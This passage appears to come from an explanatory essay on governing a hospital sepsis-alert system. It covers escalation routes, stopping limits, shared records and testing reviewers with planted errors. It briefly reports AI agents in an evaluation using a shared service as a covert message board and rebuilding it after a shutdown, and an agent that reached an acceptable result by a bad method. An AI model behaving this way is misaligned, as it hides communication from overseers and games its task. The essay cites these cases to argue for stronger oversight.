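Passi and Singh want deployers to adopt a system only if the vendor agrees to log access, the right to an independent assessment, and rules on keeping and disclosing data. The hospital should settle these terms before it signs the contract, because a vendor has much less reason to agree to them after something has gone wrong. The hospital should also define in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where the system reaches an acceptable result by a bad method, as the agent in the fruit fly task did. It should name the people who can halt the system, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest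 an output, and give them time and training for the job. Finally, it needs controls for individuals, review and escalation for teams, and audits for the whole organisation.

Passi and Singh base this advice on fieldwork and interviews. They did not test whether organisations that follow it catch more failures.

People can be allowed to see how a system works without being allowed to change it. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) analysed 269 comments from interviews and focus groups about systems such as video surveillance. Participants, who included security staff, police and business owners, wanted to know how the system produced its alerts but thought that only designated people should control its main settings. This is evidence of what people prefer rather than of what works, but the preference makes sense in a hospital, where a nurse who could raise the alert threshold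 on a busy night might also silence the alarm for the next shift.

### One record with three views

The hospital's design starts with a single record of events. For each patient, the record includes the alarm's scores and the data behind them, the version of the model, what the nurse saw and did, and whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. It also includes every change to the alarm, who made it and why.

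Each group gets its own view of this record.

| | Clinicians | Informatics team | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information | How often alerts with this score are right on this ward, and how many septic patients the alarm misses | Alerts, misses and data faults by ward, shift and model version | Septic patients whom both the alarm and the staff missed, results against her limits, and unresolved warnings |
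| Immediate notice | Outages and changes to the alarm | Unusual patterns, including silence | Any suspension or breach of a limit |
| Powers | Override the alarm and report a concern | Suspend the alarm, and adjust it within the limits | Change the limits, the budget or the contract |
| Off limits | Changing the settings | Loosening the limits or approving its own restart | Editing or delaying a warning |

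**Notice of changes.** A notice should include what clinicians need to do differently. If it just says "Version 4.2 installed", a nurse won't know that from Monday the alarm will go off about a third less often and miss about three more septic patients in every 100.

The hospital sets an alert budget, which caps how many alerts the team may send one person in a given time. Duke settled on four an hour. If a new version would send six, the team has to raise the alert threshold, find another nurse or ask the executive to approve the heavier load.

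The team also needs a limit on its own warnings. Salgado-Criado gives the example of anti-money-laundering staff who get more warnings than they can handle, so it helps to automate the low-priority ones. Someone should still check a sample of the warnings the software closes. Suppose it closes 300 a day and 1% of them are real. An analyst who checks 15 a day will find a real one on only about 14% of days, but will almost certainly find at least one over a month.

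The executive sets the **stopping limits** before the alarm goes live, when nobody's reputation depends on keeping it on. Salgado-Criado expects deployers to define acceptable ranges for their own setting and revise them with experience.

Choosing a limit is hard because small numbers vary by chance. Suppose the alarm normally finds 60% of septic patients and a ward has 20 of them a month. If the team has to suspend the alarm whenever it finds fewer than half, chance alone will cause a suspension in about 13% of months, or more than one a month on average across ten such wards. A limit of 40% would reduce that to about 2% of months. But if the alarm deteriorated and found only 45% of patients, its monthly result would fall below the 40% limit in only 25% of months, compared with 59% for the 50% limit. The hospital can use both limits, so that the team investigates when the result is below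 50%, and when it is below 40% the team suspends the alarm and the ward screens patients by hand.

The team sends its warnings to the executive and the head of department at the same time, so nobody can soften them before the executive reads them. Once a month, she also reads ten reports picked at random, including some that staff have closed as harmless. She will soon notice if reports marked "medium priority" include cases where patients nearly died.

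### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose only nine of the last 20 septic patients on a ward triggered an alert. In the earlier example, an analyst labelled such a drop "model drift, medium priority", and the executive renewed the contract without hearing about it. With a set route, the hospital would respond as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** fewer than 10 of a ward's last 20 septic patients had an alert, or a clinician reports a concern | The software or the clinician contacts the analyst on duty, and then the informatics lead if the analyst doesn't respond within 30 minutes | At once |
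| **Check:** look for a fault, tell the ward and suspend the alarm if necessary | Analyst on duty | 4 hours |
| **Recipient:** tell the executive what the team knows and doesn't know | Informatics lead | 24 hours |
| **Decision:** keep, restrict or stop the alarm on that ward | Executive | 48 hours |
| **Reply:** tell the person who raised the concern what the hospital decided and why | Informatics lead | 72 hours |
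| **Restart:** review the evidence and record the reasons for switching the alarm back on | Clinical safety officer | Before any restart |

The informatics lead should describe the problem to the executive in terms of missed patients, not "model drift". The deadlines apply even if nobody has found the cause. Software can start them, so the hospital avoids a weakness of OpenAI's disclosure deadlines, which start only when an employee flags a case.

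The reply matters because a nurse who reports a problem and hears nothing may not report the next one. It also lets her correct the team if it has misunderstood her, and she can take an unsatisfactory answer to the clinical safety officer. The reply is easy to leave out because no patient seems to suffer without it.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why someone other than the repair team should approve a restart. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report to explain what happened beforehand. Weeks before the breach, security staff noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people who led the later security response didn't know about the message board. They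 dealt with the immediate vulnerability and tightened access. The evaluations then resumed, and the agents set up another message board.

Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem made the next one easier to accept. He recommends that a safety team review findings from both research and security staff before work resumes, that the team have the power to refuse, and that the company record its reasons. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can restart them. At the hospital, the clinical safety officer would check the shared record for earlier warnings about the alarm, because a successful repair may have fixed only the latest symptom.

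### Testing oversight with planted errors

A hospital could set all this up and still catch few errors. To check, it can replay past cases with known outcomes, altering some so that the alarm's result is wrong. The hospital mixes these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many of the wrong results they catch. When a reviewer responds to a replayed case, the software tells her it was a test and cancels any order she has made, so that nobody acts on it.

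With the error rates from Michigan in 2021, a hospital group that admits 1,000 patients a day would get about 200 wrong results a day from its alarm, roughly 160 false alerts and 40 missed cases of sepsis. Suppose the group employs reviewers to check the results, and over a month it gives them 200 planted errors in the same proportions. They catch 130, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately:

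0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

The reviewers' true catch rate for planted errors is probably between 58% and 72%. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, they miss about 70 of the 200 real errors each day, give or take 13.

Reviewers may catch one kind of error much more often than the other, which the total doesn't show. Suppose the reviewers caught 118 of the 160 false alerts (74%) but only 12 of the 40 missed cases (30%). The 70 errors a day would then be 42 false alerts and 28 septic patients whom both the alarm and the reviewers missed.

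The reviewers are a weak safety net for patients who never triggered an alert, so if a patient looks ill, a nurse shouldn't assume that a reviewer would have called by now.

The informatics team should find out why reviewers miss these patients. Perhaps their screen lists flagged patients first, and they run out of time before they reach the others. The team should also plant more missed cases next time, because 12 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from 18% to 45%. It shouldn't assume that a small improvement is real. If the overall rate rose from 65% to 70% in a second test of 200, the rise could easily be chance, but a rise to 75% probably wouldn't be.

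For the executive, the 28 patients are part of the residual risk. If ward nurses find three quarters of them on their rounds, as in the earlier example, seven a day are still missed. She has to decide whether to accept that, pay for more reviewers or restrict the alarm to patients for whom it works better. Before the test, she should have set a minimum catch rate and specified whether the estimate or the bottom of the interval has to reach it. With a minimum of 60%, the alarm would pass if judged on the estimate of 65% but fail if judged on the bottom of the interval.

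### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

Airports already test people in this way. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' baggage. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these added threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of them.

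However, some of the planted threats looked fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found these problems in 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

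If something similar happened at the hospital group, its 65% catch rate would be too high. Suppose 68 of the 200 planted errors (34%) look odd, and reviewers catch 62 of those. Their other 68 catches would come from the 132 realistic errors, a rate of 52%. At that rate, they would miss about 97 real errors a day instead of 70. The hospital could check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which cases had looked artificial, and recalculating the rate without those cases.

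Realistic planted errors can still be too easy, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they know about. The hospital draws its replayed cases from patients whose sepsis somebody eventually recognised, so the test may leave out the most obscure cases.

Planting errors also changes how people search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches when the researchers added 50 searches with known answers and feedback. In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added searches contained it.

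Students looking for letters are doing a very different task from doctors reading patient records, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, planting four false alerts for every missed case could train reviewers mainly to spot false alerts. The measured rate might also fall once the hospital stopped planting errors. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to a belief that targets are more common, and that belief would probably fade without regular reminders. A hospital should therefore keep testing at a low level and include plenty of the errors that do the most harm.

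### Conflicts between the goals

Every safeguard adds work for somebody, and too many can overload staff. The 50% limit causes a little over one false investigation a month across ten wards. Each takes four hours, which is worthwhile to catch a faulty alarm. But if the hospital added 20 such triggers, each with the same rate of false alarms, its analysts would spend about 100 hours a month investigating chance variation. Participants in the study by Mafi and colleagues also associated false alarms with legal and organisational trouble. The hospital should therefore count internal warnings against the alert budget, and remove any trigger that has produced nothing useful in a year, unless it guards against a rare disaster.

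If the hospital records how many septic patients the alarm missed, a court could treat that record as evidence that the executive knew about the problem. The hospital's lawyer might reasonably advise against measuring it. But without the record, the executive would struggle to prove that she took reasonable steps, and staff would be less likely to find the patients. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can ease this conflict by keeping some of the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved organisations out of lawsuits, though it doesn't cover patients' medical records. The hospital also has to protect its staff, because recording every alert a nurse dismisses is a form of surveillance. It could give managers only totals by ward unless there is an incident to investigate.

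**Pressure to report good news.** A team that chooses its own planted errors can choose easy ones, and a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate has a reason to allow this. Somebody outside the team should select the errors and count the results. But outsiders feel the pressure too. According to Singh, METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it back influenced some judgements during the drafting and redaction for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although it stood by its main conclusions. The hospital could appoint its outside reviewers for fixed terms of several years, so that they don't have to please it to be rehired each year.

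**Testing in small organisations.** If each planted error takes ten minutes to prepare and two to review, a test with 200 of them takes 40 hours. A hospital group can spare that time, but a clinic with two doctors probably can't. A test with 20 would take only four hours, but if the doctors caught 13, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Ten clinics with the same alarm could pool their results, which would give a good estimate of their average but wouldn't show which clinic was worst. A professional body would be a better organiser than the vendor, which benefits from a high score.

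A small clinic can also do without most of the structure. It still needs a named person who can switch the alarm off, a way to find sepsis without the alarm, a log of errors and somebody outside the clinic to call. The outside contact matters most where one doctor holds all three roles, because she would otherwise have nobody else to report concerns to.

### Tested parts and proposals

Planted errors have been used in practice the longest, but in airports, and the evidence that they make people better at finding rare targets comes mostly from laboratories. Duke has used a limit on alerts in a working hospital. Regulators already require some of the other parts, such as incident reports and the power to stop a system, but this doesn't prove that they work.

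The combined design is only a proposal. Nobody has shown that a shared record with three views leads to better decisions than an ordinary dashboard, or that the escalation deadlines are right. The stopping limits use numbers from an invented ward.

A hospital could test much of this at modest cost. It could introduce the design on half its wards, chosen at random, and on the rest six months later. During those months it would simulate the same faults on both sets of wards, such as a laboratory feed that appears to stop, and measure how long the team took to notice them and how long the executive took to hear about them. Ten wards would be too few to show whether the design reduced deaths, but enough to show whether it cut the time a warning takes to arrive from weeks to a day.
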